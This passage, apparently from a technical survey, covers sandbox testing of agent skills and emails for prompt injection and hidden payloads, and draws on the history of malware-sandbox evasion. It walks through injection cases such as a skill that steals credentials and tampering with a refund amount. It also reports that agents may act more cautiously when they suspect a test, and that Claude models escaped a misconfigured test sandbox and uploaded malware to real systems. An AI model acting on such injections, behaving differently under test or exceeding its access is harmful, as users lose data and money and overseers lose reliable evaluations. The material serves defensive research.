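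These differences are uncertain because the tests may have been small. The recall, precision and false-positive rates for the first two removals are consistent with tests on 25 harmful and 25 benign skills from each benchmark. If those were the sample sizes, a 10% false-positive rate means five false alarms among 50 benign skills. The verifier's reported figures on MalSkillBench are consistent with each other only if the test had two benign skills for every 21 harmful ones, so its 50% false-positive rate could reflect a single false alarm.

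Removing the control runs also reduced recall on SkillTrustBench from 96.12% to 76.00%. This is odd because subtracting the control runs' findings can only remove detections, so recall shouldn't fall without that step. The ablations may have used easier or harder skills than the main test. All three checks plausibly reduce false alarms, but the study doesn't show by how much.

The contract is another weak point, because a language model has to work out what a skill is for. Scores averaged 93.57 when one model both generated the tests and judged the results, but 73.89 when two different models shared the work. Control runs can show that a skill caused an effect, but they can't settle a disagreement about whether the advertised task needed that effect.

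### How much one control run proves

An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so an effect can be missing from a control run by chance. Suppose an agent opens the key file by accident in 20% of runs, with or without the skill. A single pair of runs will then wrongly blame the skill 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. Subtracting everything seen in any of five control runs cuts this to 0.2 × 0.8⁵, or about 7%. But the accident will appear in at least one of the five controls 67% of the time, and subtraction would then miss a skill that does steal the keys. With many runs, comparing how often the effect occurs with and without the skill is better.

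Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured this variation. They replayed AgentDojo episodes exactly up to the step at which the agent first read an injection, then let the agent continue several times from the same point. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys from starting point s, and ȳ the overall rate of obedience. The share of the variation already settled when the agent reads the injection is

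V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 when a given starting point leads to the same outcome every time, so one run is enough, and 0 when the starting point makes no difference. For the small model Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 when the model acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned.

Among the models that reasoned, two runs from the same point disagreed in 6% to 35% of cases. Qwen3-8B needed three to 11 runs per task on three of the four AgentDojo suites before a majority vote had a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome. Most of the models were small or old, so current agents will have different rates, but a tester can measure them the same way.

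The matched starting states also need checking against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies diverged from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. But five copies of the same state always agreed, so comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the error.

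The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every divergence. The final grades were the same throughout, so this error might not have changed a verdict. Still, a tester should compare a restored copy with the original run before using the copy as a control.

### When removing the content removes the task

The obvious control for a skill is the same task without the skill. This doesn't work for an invoice email, because without the email the assistant has no invoice to enter. A simple comparison would therefore attribute the legitimate entry to the email as well. The ideal control is the same email without the injected line.

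Benchmark designers have clean copies of the content, without the injected attack. Liu used them to label test data by making the same tool call in a clean environment and an injected one, then comparing the outputs. An earlier attempt searched the outputs for the attack's exact text, but it labelled every output with one type of attack as benign because AgentDojo had wrapped the lines differently.

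To train agents that resist delayed injections, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) need to identify when an agent goes wrong. In *CODEL*, they give a judge model the attacked run and a clean reference trajectory, which is a record of the same task with untampered tool outputs. The judge looks for the first action that appears only in the attacked run and that only the injection can explain.

In one example, a landlord's notice raises the rent and asks the tenant to update a standing order. A false correction added by the attacker also leads the agent to send €50 to another account. The agent updates the standing order in both runs but makes the extra payment in only one. On 80 samples from each of three datasets, the judge's accuracy against human labels was between 90% and 93.75%.

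When Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent continued with normal steps before the harmful one, the attacks' success rate against TSGuard, a model that checks each proposed tool call, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. A sandbox comparison that stopped soon after the agent read the content could miss such a delayed step.

A company checking its mail has no clean copy of a suspect email. The method by He and colleagues weakens the content's influence instead of removing it. It rewrites tool outputs so that commands become descriptions, remarks to the reader are put in the third person, and claims that one step requires another become neutral statements. The invoice would keep its amount and due date, while the extra line would become a statement that the text mentions sending contracts.

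The ideal measure of the content's influence on a tool call c is

CE(c) = log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the call with the original content and p₀(c) is its probability when the content supplies facts but no steering. Most commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard checks whether an equivalent call still appears after the rewriting. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed, so that harmless differences in planning can't build up between the two versions. MELON hides the user's task in its second run, whereas AttriGuard keeps the task and weakens the content.

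AttriGuard stopped all the fixed attacks in its developers' tests. An adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 6.6% of the time against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defences. The tests left out tasks in which the user lets the content decide what to do, such as following a to-do list, which caused false alarms for MELON.

### Tampering with the user's own task

An attacker can also leave the task in place and change one detail. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering and build 90 test cases around it. In one, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record, where the authorised amount is $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim for a refund of $1,074.99. The agent has to issue a refund either way, so comparing which tools it used with and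 without the attack would not reveal the tampering.

Comparing the amounts would reveal a difference, but two honest invoices also lead to different payments. Zhang and colleagues therefore define injection as planted content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to make. The user made the order record the authority on the refund, so the buyer's figure counts as injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a false reason would be misinformation rather than injection, because the buyer is the right source for it.

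The researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack for each case, all aimed at the same harmful outcome. The table shows average success rates across five models, first without a defence and then with one that detects and removes injected text.

| What the planted text tries to change | No defence | Detection and removal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for making the decision | 21.2% | 5.4% |
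| The expected consequences | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Removal works well against text that gives the agent a new goal and poorly against false facts, which look like ordinary data. Limiting which tools the agent may use, and with what arguments, reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent needs the same tool for the genuine task. CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and accepts amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, reduced the rate to 1.3%. But agents using it completed only 13.3% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

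A sandbox can catch tampering if its policy includes the right answer. A tester who invents a dispute knows the correct refund and can flag any other amount. For the invoice email, the test accounts could hold the supplier's known bank details, with a rule against payments to any other account. That rule would also flag a supplier that had really changed banks, so someone would have to call the supplier to check.

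### Whether to block an injection that failed

Suppose the test agent reads the invoice email, mentions the request for the contracts and refuses it. The email still contains an attack, but Gupta and Tembey would label the attack unsuccessful, because they require visible, material compliance and exclude responses that quote, warn about or refuse the injection. *SkillSentry* would not report a violation either, because it requires a completed effect.

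One reason to block content after a failed attack is that the failure is weak evidence of how the next agent will respond. Zhang and colleagues used a model to label how two undefended agents responded to planted content. GLM-5 explicitly resisted in 25.1% of runs and showed no sign of engaging with the content in 61.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 44.3% and 43.4%. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, similarly attributes many apparent failures to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file.

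Whether an agent counts as having failed also depends on how strictly the tester defines a successful attack. Jia and colleagues counted a transfer to the attacker's account as compliance even if the subject line was wrong, while AgentDojo's official check requires the agent to complete the whole goal. In banking tasks, one agent obeyed 48% of the time by the first definition and 34% by the second. The stricter check can miss harmful transfers, because the user loses the money even if the subject line is wrong.

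A classifier can't reliably pick out the attacks that would have worked. In *Confidently Wrong*, attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded about as often (39% to 44% of the time) as those they caught (37% to 46%).

The machine-learning conference ICML punishes attempts at prompt injection whether or not they succeed. Its *Publication Ethics* treats hidden text that asks a language model for a favourable review as misconduct, even though the 2025 conference banned reviewers from using such models. The document compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take it.

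But the same policy allows hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers who use language models. The 2026 conference's scientific integrity chair said such prompts caught hundreds of its reviewers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A filter that blocked every paper with a hidden instruction would also block papers containing these permitted prompts.

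Blocking also keeps agents from using the rest of the content, which may be useful, and attackers could exploit this. Anyone who can comment on a web page or edit a shared document could make all of it unavailable to agents by adding an obvious injection. A penalty can also be out of proportion. In 2025, ICML found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel.

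The better response depends on who wrote the content and whether the injected part can be separated from the rest. A marketplace should usually reject a skill that tries to steal credentials, even if the test agent refused, because the publisher is responsible for the whole package and users can often choose another skill. For the invoice email, a company would do better to withhold the extra line, deliver the amount and due date, and ask a person to check with the supplier. A sandbox has to report attempted hijacks separately from completed ones to support both decisions.

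## Making the test environment real enough for hidden behaviour to appear

If a company runs the supplier's invoice email through a sandbox and the test agent only enters the amount and due date, the email may be clean or the test may have missed an attack. The sandbox may have had no contracts to steal, the extra line may apply only on the last day of the month, or the test agent may have ignored a line that the company's own assistant would obey. The record looks the same in every case. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that one attempt does not cover everything a skill can do, and that seeing no malicious action is not enough to call it benign.

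A clean run is stronger evidence of safety when the test runs have higher coverage, which is the share of an item's possible behaviours that they trigger. Coverage depends on environment fidelity, which is how closely the sandbox resembles the setting where people would use the content.

### What a payload may be waiting for

A payload may need a file that a bare sandbox lacks. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a skill that organises files and sends certain types away for review. In an empty folder it sends nothing, but in a folder that contains the agent's login details it leaks them. A payload may also need a particular input. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), which studies malicious updates to tools that agents already use, tested an update that caused harm, and raised alerts, only on inputs that met a certain condition.

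Ji and colleagues sorted every wild skill that SkillDetonate missed by cause. In most cases, the agent did not follow the malicious instruction. Other skills needed a live server, a key for an online service or an account that the sandbox did not provide, and silently did nothing without it. The few remaining skills ran past the 900-second limit.

Longer runs and more test accounts would fix some of these misses. Misses that occur because the agent declines to follow an instruction are harder to fix, and Ji and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for their method. How to treat a skill whose server is offline is also a policy question. The skill can't steal anything while the server is down, but its author could bring the server back after the skill has passed the test.

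Even skills that already look suspicious often trigger no runtime indicators in a sandbox. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) selected 4,287 suspicious skills from a collection of 98,380 and ran them in a sandbox. Only 762 triggered any runtime indicator, and two researchers who reviewed those by hand confirmed 157 as malicious. The other 3,525 may have been harmless, or they may have needed conditions that the runs never met, so 157 is better read as a minimum.

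### Running without reading first

*SkillSentry* normally reads a skill to decide what to test. Its developers also tried running skills without that guidance, reading them without running them, and running the full system without decoys. The table shows each version's recall on three benchmarks, one of which, HarmfulSkillBench, contains only harmful skills.

| Version | HarmfulSkillBench | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
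|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.50% | 96.12% | 94.74% |
| Reading only | 78.00% | 80.00% | 84.00% |
| Running only | 2.00% | 8.00% | 4.00% |
| Full system without decoys | 78.00% | 80.00% | 84.00% |

Running the package without the rest of the system raised no false alarms but missed almost everything. The developers say this is because tasks chosen without knowledge of the package rarely set off a hidden trigger. The gap between this method and the full system is far too large to be due to chance, even if the samples were as small as they seem to have been in the tests without control runs.

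The effect of removing decoys is less certain. Without them, average F1 on the two mixed benchmarks fell from 96.26 to 85.48, and recall was the same as for reading alone. This fits the idea that running a skill adds few detections if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. But removing the dual-use review lowered average F1 about as much, to 85.31, and also reduced recall. That review can only cancel findings, so removing it should not have reduced recall. As with the control runs, the smaller tests may have used harder skills, in which case decoys contribute less than the table suggests.

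SkillDetonate, by contrast, detected 87.6% of the wild skills in their original form without being told what to look for. The wild skills themselves are part of the reason. *MalSkillBench*, which supplied them, reports that 86.3% of its 703 wild skills use a fake prerequisite, a program that the user or agent must install before the skill will work. Almost any task would lead an agent to such an instruction. Two accounts published 81% of these skills, so they represent a few large campaigns more than the full range of possible attacks. Ji and colleagues also tested only the 622 that worked in one Linux sandbox, which excluded many cases that depend on an unusual environment.

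SkillDetonate uses markers in place of every file on the sensitive list, so nobody has to guess which decoy files a skill will try to read. Its integrity rule also lets it flag a fake prerequisite without determining what that program would have done.

A high score on these wild skills does not guarantee a high score on other attacks. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the wild skills because it recognises the malware that the large campaigns deliver, but it caught only 21.6% of the whole benchmark. SkillDetonate's 87.6% is good evidence about campaigns that have already appeared in marketplaces, but much weaker evidence about skills that wait for a rare condition.

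Hidden triggers probably don't explain all of *SkillSentry*'s misses either. Most of MalSkillBench consists of generated attacks, and its developers kept only those that took effect, or that the agent noticed and refused, during an ordinary task matching the skill's advertised purpose. An unguided sandbox should have been able to trigger many of them. *SkillSentry* may have found so few partly because it requires a completed effect as proof, and an attack that only changes what the agent writes may leave none.

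### Fitting the environment to the suspicion

After reading a skill, *SkillSentry* adds only the decoy that the suspected behaviour needs. For example, if a script looks for a certain folder, *SkillSentry* puts a fake one in the sandbox. If the run shows that another condition is missing, *SkillSentry* adds it for the next run, provided both the package and the record of the run support the change. The process stops when the behaviour appears or no supported change remains. Small additions keep the runs with and without the decoy comparable.

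One skill, Mission Control, advertised a read-only monitoring dashboard. Whatever the developer intended, an optional setup script in the package contradicted that description by making a shared log folder writable by every user of the computer. Skill Vetter read the package and judged it normal. *SkillSentry* created a fake log folder, ran the script and recorded a change in permissions that did not happen in the control run.

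Lan and Xiao prepare the whole task in a similar way. A language model identifies which tools a skill might use and what the skill could damage. The model then writes a plausible user request and lists the files, fake credentials and stored memories that the run needs. If the run breaks down before it reaches the suspected behaviour, a second model diagnoses the fault and tries again, for example with more time or corrected file permissions. Without these repairs, a crashed run can leave the same empty record as a harmless skill.

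They tested this method on 50 malicious and 50 benign skills:

| Method | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and Xiao's full method | 44 | 4 |
| Same method without its library of attack patterns and past runs | 41 | 8 |
| Most accurate static scanner | 35 | 6 |
| Same scanner with a language model | 49 | 45 |

The library of known attacks seems to help, though the difference is only three malicious and four benign skills. In another test, an automated attacker rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds. Two static scanners went from detecting all 20 to detecting none within two rounds, while the sandbox still caught 19 or 20. But the attacker chose each new version using the static scanners' scores and never tried to evade the sandbox. The test shows that rewriting a skill to fool a static scanner leaves its behaviour visible, but it did not measure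 how well the sandbox would detect skills written to evade it.

Some of the sandbox's success also came from the test agent reading code during the run. One skill for tidying reports contained a script that would send out the agent's login details if the report used certain words. The agent opened the script, recognised the theft and refused to run it. No data left the sandbox, but Lan and Xiao still classed the skill as harmful because the record contained the malicious code. An agent that had not read the script first might have run it on a report without those words and left nothing suspicious in the record.

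A tester can also start the same code in several ways. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (2026) studies skills that lead an agent to insert malicious code into a script. To check whether the inserted code works, the tester runs the script directly, with the example commands from the skill's instructions, and with other arguments it accepts. The tester then uses the result of the attempt that gets furthest into the changed code. Trying several commands improves coverage of scripts but is less useful for prose instructions, which have no fixed list of commands to try.

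### Simulated tools and real systems

Sandbox designers have to decide which parts of the environment to simulate. *SkillSentry* uses a language model to simulate the environment, so it can create a mail service or a customer database for a single test. Lan and Xiao run the agent in an isolated environment and replace missing services with small stand-in programs, such as a fake Gmail command. A stand-in gives fixed responses and records each request. The record shows what the skill tried to do with the service, even though no real account exists.

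Simulation makes it easy to try many settings, but a simulated tool may behave differently from the real one. It may accept a command that the real service would reject, or lack a feature that an attack needs. The simulation in *GitInject*, for example, missed most of the attacks that worked on GitHub.

A real operating system avoids many of these errors, but only for the system the tester chose. SkillDetonate runs on Linux, so a payload that needs Windows will not work there. *EvoRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a user's files and applications, records process and network events with a tool built into Windows. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if evidence confirms the intended effect, so an agent's promise to comply is not enough.

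Even a real system can differ from ordinary use in a small way that hides an attack. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, one malicious update raised no alert in the sandbox and then attacked during ordinary use, because it acted only when a system setting had the value found outside the sandbox. That difference was specific to the researchers' sandbox setup. A reasonable approach is to use simulation to find conditions worth testing and then repeat the important tests on a copy of the real system, although none of these studies measures that combination.

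### The model and framework that run the test

Zhuang and colleagues measured how much the agent matters by running the same 91 malicious tasks with different models and frameworks. An agent framework is the software around a model that loads its skills and turns its output into actions. In the table, "plain" means a model with a minimal set of tools instead of a framework such as Codex CLI or Claude Code.

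| Model and framework | Attack succeeded | Agent blocked or refused it | Not triggered | No evidence of attack | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 43 | 0 | 10 | 38 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plain | 55 | 0 | 7 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | 17 | 30 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
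| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GLM 5.1, plain | 73 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6, plain | 75 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

Given the same tasks, a sandbox that reported only completed attacks would have found 19% of these malicious skills when running plain Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82% when running plain Kimi K2.6. Newer models will have different rates, but a defender who tests with one model and deploys another that completes attacks more often would still miss some attacks that work on the deployed model.

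The framework's effect differed between the models. With GPT-5.4-mini, Codex CLI helped the agent get further into the malicious workflows, and more attacks succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code increased both successful attacks and refusals, and no run ended without evidence. A framework that makes an agent better at following a skill also gives it more chances to encounter the payload, which helps a sandbox expose hidden behaviour but is dangerous in deployment.

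Refusals can therefore be as informative as successful attacks. If the sandbox had counted both as detections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code would have exposed 89 of the 91 malicious tasks, 56 of them only through refusals. It refused none of the 50 benign tasks. This is an optimistic estimate of a detector's performance, because the judge knew in advance what each attack was supposed to do.

Several sandboxes treat refusals as some kind of evidence. Lan and Xiao use a separate verdict for harmful behaviour that the agent blocked. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) combines analysis of a skill's text and code with test runs. It does not count a refusal, an unmet condition or an incomplete run as evidence that a skill is safe.

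A user's saved preferences may matter too. Zhuang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code the profile of a hurried developer who dislikes security checks and requests for confirmation. Refusals fell from 56 to 52, but successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31. Differences this small could be due to chance. A company that wants to know how its own assistant would react should still copy the assistant's standing instructions into the sandbox.

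The form of the attack affects the result even when the agent stays the same. To build its collection, *MalSkillBench* generated 3,757 candidate attacks and ran them with one agent, OpenCode. It accepted 94.5% of those carried by code and 75.8% of those carried only by written instructions. Among the written attacks, it accepted 89.7% when the malicious purpose shaped the whole skill, but 62.5% when the instruction was hidden in the text. Hiding an instruction from human readers also seems to make an agent less likely to act on it.

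These rates are higher than a defender should expect from single runs, because the developers revised failed attacks up to three times and accepted written attacks that the agent recognised and refused. The order of the rates is still informative, because a script usually does the same thing whenever it runs in the same environment, while a written instruction works only if the agent follows it.

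Ji and colleagues suggest training a special test agent to carry out every instruction in a skill, much as some malware tools force a program down branches it would not normally take. Such an agent could reach payloads that a careful model avoids. But it would also follow instructions that no deployed agent would, so a company would also need to test its production model to learn what threatens its own assistant. Models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, so even the production model may behave more carefully in the sandbox than in deployment.

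### How many runs are enough

If each independent run exposes the payload with probability p, the chance of at least one detection in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have at least a 95% chance of catching the payload, a defender needs n runs, where n is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) rounded up to a whole number. The table compares n with the average number of successful attacks if the same content reaches 100,000 agents with the same p.

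| Chance of the attack in one run | Runs for a 95% chance of detection | Expected successes among 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 50,000 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10 |

Rare behaviour hurts the defender much more than the attacker. If a skill's attack succeeds in 1% of runs (p = 0.01), a defender who runs the skill ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, while an attacker who reaches 100,000 agents can expect about 1,000 successes. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* reports the probability that a skill succeeds when an agent runs it k times, which is the same quantity from the attacker's side.

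If the sandbox lacks the trigger, the chance p of exposing the payload in any run is zero, so more runs won't help. Some users may still have the trigger. Suppose 1% of 100,000 agents have the file that a skill looks for, and the attack succeeds in 20% of runs when the file is there. If each agent runs the skill once, the attack will succeed against about 200 of them, even though it would never appear in a sandbox without the file.

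Changing the setting between runs is therefore often better than repeating one set-up. Suppose 30% of plausible settings contain the trigger, and the attack works in 20% of runs in those settings. A defender who picks one setting at random and uses it for 14 runs has about a 29% chance of detection, and more runs cannot raise it above 30%. If the defender instead picks a new setting at random for each run, each run has a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) of exposing the payload. The chance of detection is then 58% after 14 runs and reaches 95% after 49.

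This calculation assumes that the defender's settings include the trigger. Reading the package can suggest which settings to try. If the code checks for a particular file, one run with that file may reveal more than hundreds without it.

### Realism and containment

Connecting the sandbox to the internet is the most realistic way to test a payload that needs a live server, but it also lets an attack reach other people's computers. The danger is greater than in an ordinary software test because the content may be hostile and the tester may have picked an agent that readily follows its instructions.

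Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which isolation failed and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. One of the models uploaded malware. Horne's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that the malware was downloaded and run on 15 systems before it was removed.

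These tests measured the models' hacking ability and did not look for prompt injection, but a detonation sandbox could fail in the same way. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation does not isolate it, and may make it less cautious. The operator has to block the traffic at the network level and check that the block works.

Checking afterwards is harder. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for runs that might have had internet access and found three incidents. That search missed a set of connected runs, which contained a fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

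Existing sandboxes differ in how they handle outside connections. SkillDetonate lets outgoing traffic connect directly. Its markers keep real secrets in listed files from being stolen, but they would not stop a skill from using the sandbox to flood someone else's website. The *AgentTrap* tests by Zhuang and colleagues replace dangerous destinations with inactive addresses and fake receivers. This is safer, though a payload that expects a particular reply from its server may stop early.

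The sandbox doesn't always need a reply from the attacker's server. *MalSkillBench* counts an attempt to contact that server as evidence, so a blocked connection can still reveal a theft. A payload that has to download its next instructions is harder to assess, because the sandbox never sees what they would have made the agent do. A policy can treat the attempted download itself as a violation, but it will then also flag legitimate skills that install software from sources not on the approved list.

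## How malware sandboxes were evaded and what defenders learned

Antivirus companies faced the same problems long before AI agents existed. Their sandboxes had to resemble real computers, trigger behaviour that waits for a condition, and stop malware from reaching other people's machines. Attackers have been trying to recognise these sandboxes for about two decades, so there is good evidence about which defences last.

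### From signatures to detonation

Early virus scanners relied mostly on signatures of known malware. Someone had to examine a new program before a scanner could have a signature for it, and new programs began to appear too fast for people to examine them all. The testing institute AV-Test counted 973,000 unique malware samples in 2006 and almost 5.5 million in 2007, according to Dark Reading's *Tech Insight*.

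An attacker can also defeat a signature by rewriting a program's code without changing what it does. *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a tool that rewrites compiled programs this way. When it was tried on three worms, two of four commercial scanners missed all three rewritten worms, and the other two each missed one.

More advanced detectors looked for what the code does, whatever its exact form. One searched for any sequence of instructions that copies a program to another place on the disk. It recognised all three worms in their original form, but none after a tool had rewritten them. The tool replaced fixed numbers in the code, such as memory addresses, with calculations that always give the same result. A computer gets the result by running the program, but it is hard to work out beforehand. In the strongest version, predicting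 it exactly is at least as hard as 3SAT, a logic problem that no known method solves quickly in every case.

Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis must be complemented by dynamic analysis. They also considered flagging every program that looks obfuscated, but honest developers also obfuscate code to protect their intellectual property. Skill scanners have the same problem with harmless packed skills.

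### What happens to an attachment

Suppose the supplier's invoice arrives as an attached document. An automated sandbox would typically handle it in five stages:

1. **Queue.** The mail system holds the message and sends the attachment to the sandbox. If the sandbox has already tested an identical file, it can reuse the result. Otherwise a scheduler assigns the file to a free machine.
2. **Run.** The machine starts from a clean copy of its disk and opens the document in the program that the recipient would use.
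3. **Record.** The sandbox logs new processes, changes to files and settings, and network connections.
4. **Verdict.** Rules or a trained model turn the record into a score.
5. **Release.** The mail system delivers or quarantines the message, and the sandbox restores its clean disk.

The recipient has to wait for the sandbox to finish, so operators want short runs. *Does every second count?* (Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues, 2021) measured how quickly malware shows its behaviour. Most samples ran for less than two minutes or more than ten, but 98% of the code blocks that ran at all did so in the first two minutes. A malware classifier trained on the recordings was also most accurate with a two-minute window.

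The 98% figure leaves out code that never ran during the test, such as a payload that waits for an hour. It is also a poor guide to agents, which may spend the first two minutes reading a skill and planning. SkillDetonate allowed 900 seconds, and some skills still ran out of time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for agents.

### Three generations of evasion

Malware that recognises a sandbox can exit, wait or behave like an ordinary program. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of evasion into generations by what the malware checks, and proposes a fourth.

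The first generation of evasive malware looked for virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run as software on a real one. Most sandboxes use them, and early ones could be recognised by the names of their devices and drivers. Defenders removed or disguised these traces, which was largely a one-time job. The old checks also work poorly now because Windows 11 turns on some virtualisation features by default, so real computers look slightly more like virtual machines than sandboxes do. When Sui and colleagues ran 269 of these checks, an average of 9.1% gave a positive result on three real PCs, compared with 1.9% to 7.6% on sandboxes.

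Attackers also learned to recognise particular services. Anubis, a free sandbox run by a research lab in Vienna, opened in February 2007. *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware* (Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti, 2011) reports that someone was advertising a tool with "anti-Anubis" features by that September. Anyone could learn details of the sandbox by submitting a program that collected them and then reading the analysis report. A private sandbox can leak such details too, because operators share samples and a probing program may be able to send its findings over the internet. Skill sandboxes that give customers a full record of each run also risk revealing these details.

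The second generation of evasion techniques relied on timing. Recording everything a program does slows it down, and Lindorfer and colleagues found malware that timed a few harmless operations and hid its malicious behavior if the operations took too long. They also cite an argument that no sandbox can completely hide the delay from a program that can check a clock on the internet.

Defenders responded with faster monitoring and with "bare-metal" hosts, which are physical computers instead of virtual ones. *BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) used bare-metal hosts with no monitoring software on them. This left less for malware to detect, but the only evidence was network traffic and the difference between the disk before and after each run, with no record of the processes that had started during it.

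The third generation looked for signs that a person had used the computer. A sandbox that resets after every test has little browsing history and few documents. In 2017 Miramirkhani and colleagues used such signs to tell real machines from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy. Attackers can tolerate some mistakes, since malware that stays inactive on a few real computers can still infect the rest. Defenders responded by adding traces of months of use to their sandbox images, and they have to refresh these traces from time to time.

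### A possible fourth generation: missing AI software

Sui and colleagues asked whether malware could recognise a sandbox by its lack of AI software. They collected 450 traces that 41 popular open-source AI tools leave on a Windows computer, and 4,150 from a second collection of 253 projects. In February 2026 they checked for the traces on seven sandbox platforms and three PCs with AI tools, using small programs that needed no administrator rights.

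| Share of checks with a positive result | Sandboxes | PCs with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 269 older checks for virtual machines | 1.9–7.6% | 9.1% on average |
| 450 checks for AI software | 0–1.3% | 1.8–10.0% |

Twelve traces appeared on the PCs but on none of the sandboxes. To test whether AI software was the cause, the researchers added AI tools and packages to a clean PC in 214 steps. The share of the larger set that they detected rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the results of the virtual-machine checks barely changed.

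They then tried faking the traces, which raised the share to 39.6%, more than twice what the real software had produced. But a second round of checks looked for working software behind five of the traces and found that four were fake or incomplete. The fifth was left over from a genuine installation. Each check took at most about 15 lines of code.

Sui and colleagues conclude that a convincing imitation takes defenders more effort than checking for it takes attackers. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) similarly describes countermeasures to many kinds of evasion as slow to develop and resource-intensive to run. The size of the gap is less clear in Sui and colleagues' study, because setting up the fakes took only about three minutes and they didn't measure the effort of keeping real AI software up to date. A defender could also install the real tools,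 as the researchers did on their clean PC.

The clean PC had none of the twelve traces, so malware that relied on them would also miss potential victims who don't use AI tools. That might suit an attacker who only targets software developers. Sui and colleagues don't claim that any malware uses these checks yet, though they cite malware that looks for a graphics processor before it acts. A sandbox for skills or emails should be less exposed to this check, because it already contains a working agent.

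### Comparing behaviour across environments

A defender who can't build a perfect sandbox can run the same program in several imperfect ones and compare its behaviour. The defender doesn't need to know how the malware recognises a sandbox. Disarm, Lindorfer and colleagues' system, ran each sample three times in each of four sandboxes that differed in monitoring method, installed software, username and language.

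Disarm reduces each run to a set of actions, made up of network contacts and lasting changes to the system. The distance between two runs a and b is

J(a, b) = 1 − |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For two sandboxes i and j, the evasion score is

distance(i, j) − max(diameter(i), diameter(j))

Here distance(i, j) is the largest distance between a run in sandbox i and a run in sandbox j, and diameter(i) is the largest distance between two runs in sandbox i. If a sample's runs differ by up to 0.2 within each sandbox and by up to 0.7 between the two, its score is 0.5. Disarm takes the highest score across all pairs of sandboxes and flags the sample if it exceeds 0.4.

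The subtraction is necessary because about a quarter of samples made different lasting changes from one run to the next in the same sandbox. Disarm flagged 431 of 1,686 samples (26%). It would have flagged 990 (59%) if it had counted any difference in lasting changes as evasion.

A high score doesn't prove that malware was evading analysis. The team examined 185 other samples by hand and found 43 that behaved differently in at least one sandbox. Of these, 23 were evading one of the monitoring systems. The other 20 depended on how the sandbox was set up, such as whether it had certain software or English folder names. Both groups are useful to defenders because each case reveals behaviour that at least one sandbox missed.

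Kirat and colleagues compared their physical computers with three conventional sandboxes. They ran each sample once on each system, all at the same time, to reduce differences caused by changes in outside servers. They compared behaviour level by level, first checking whether both runs used the network at all, then whether they contacted the same addresses. Otherwise, hundreds of matching file changes could obscure a single suspicious connection.

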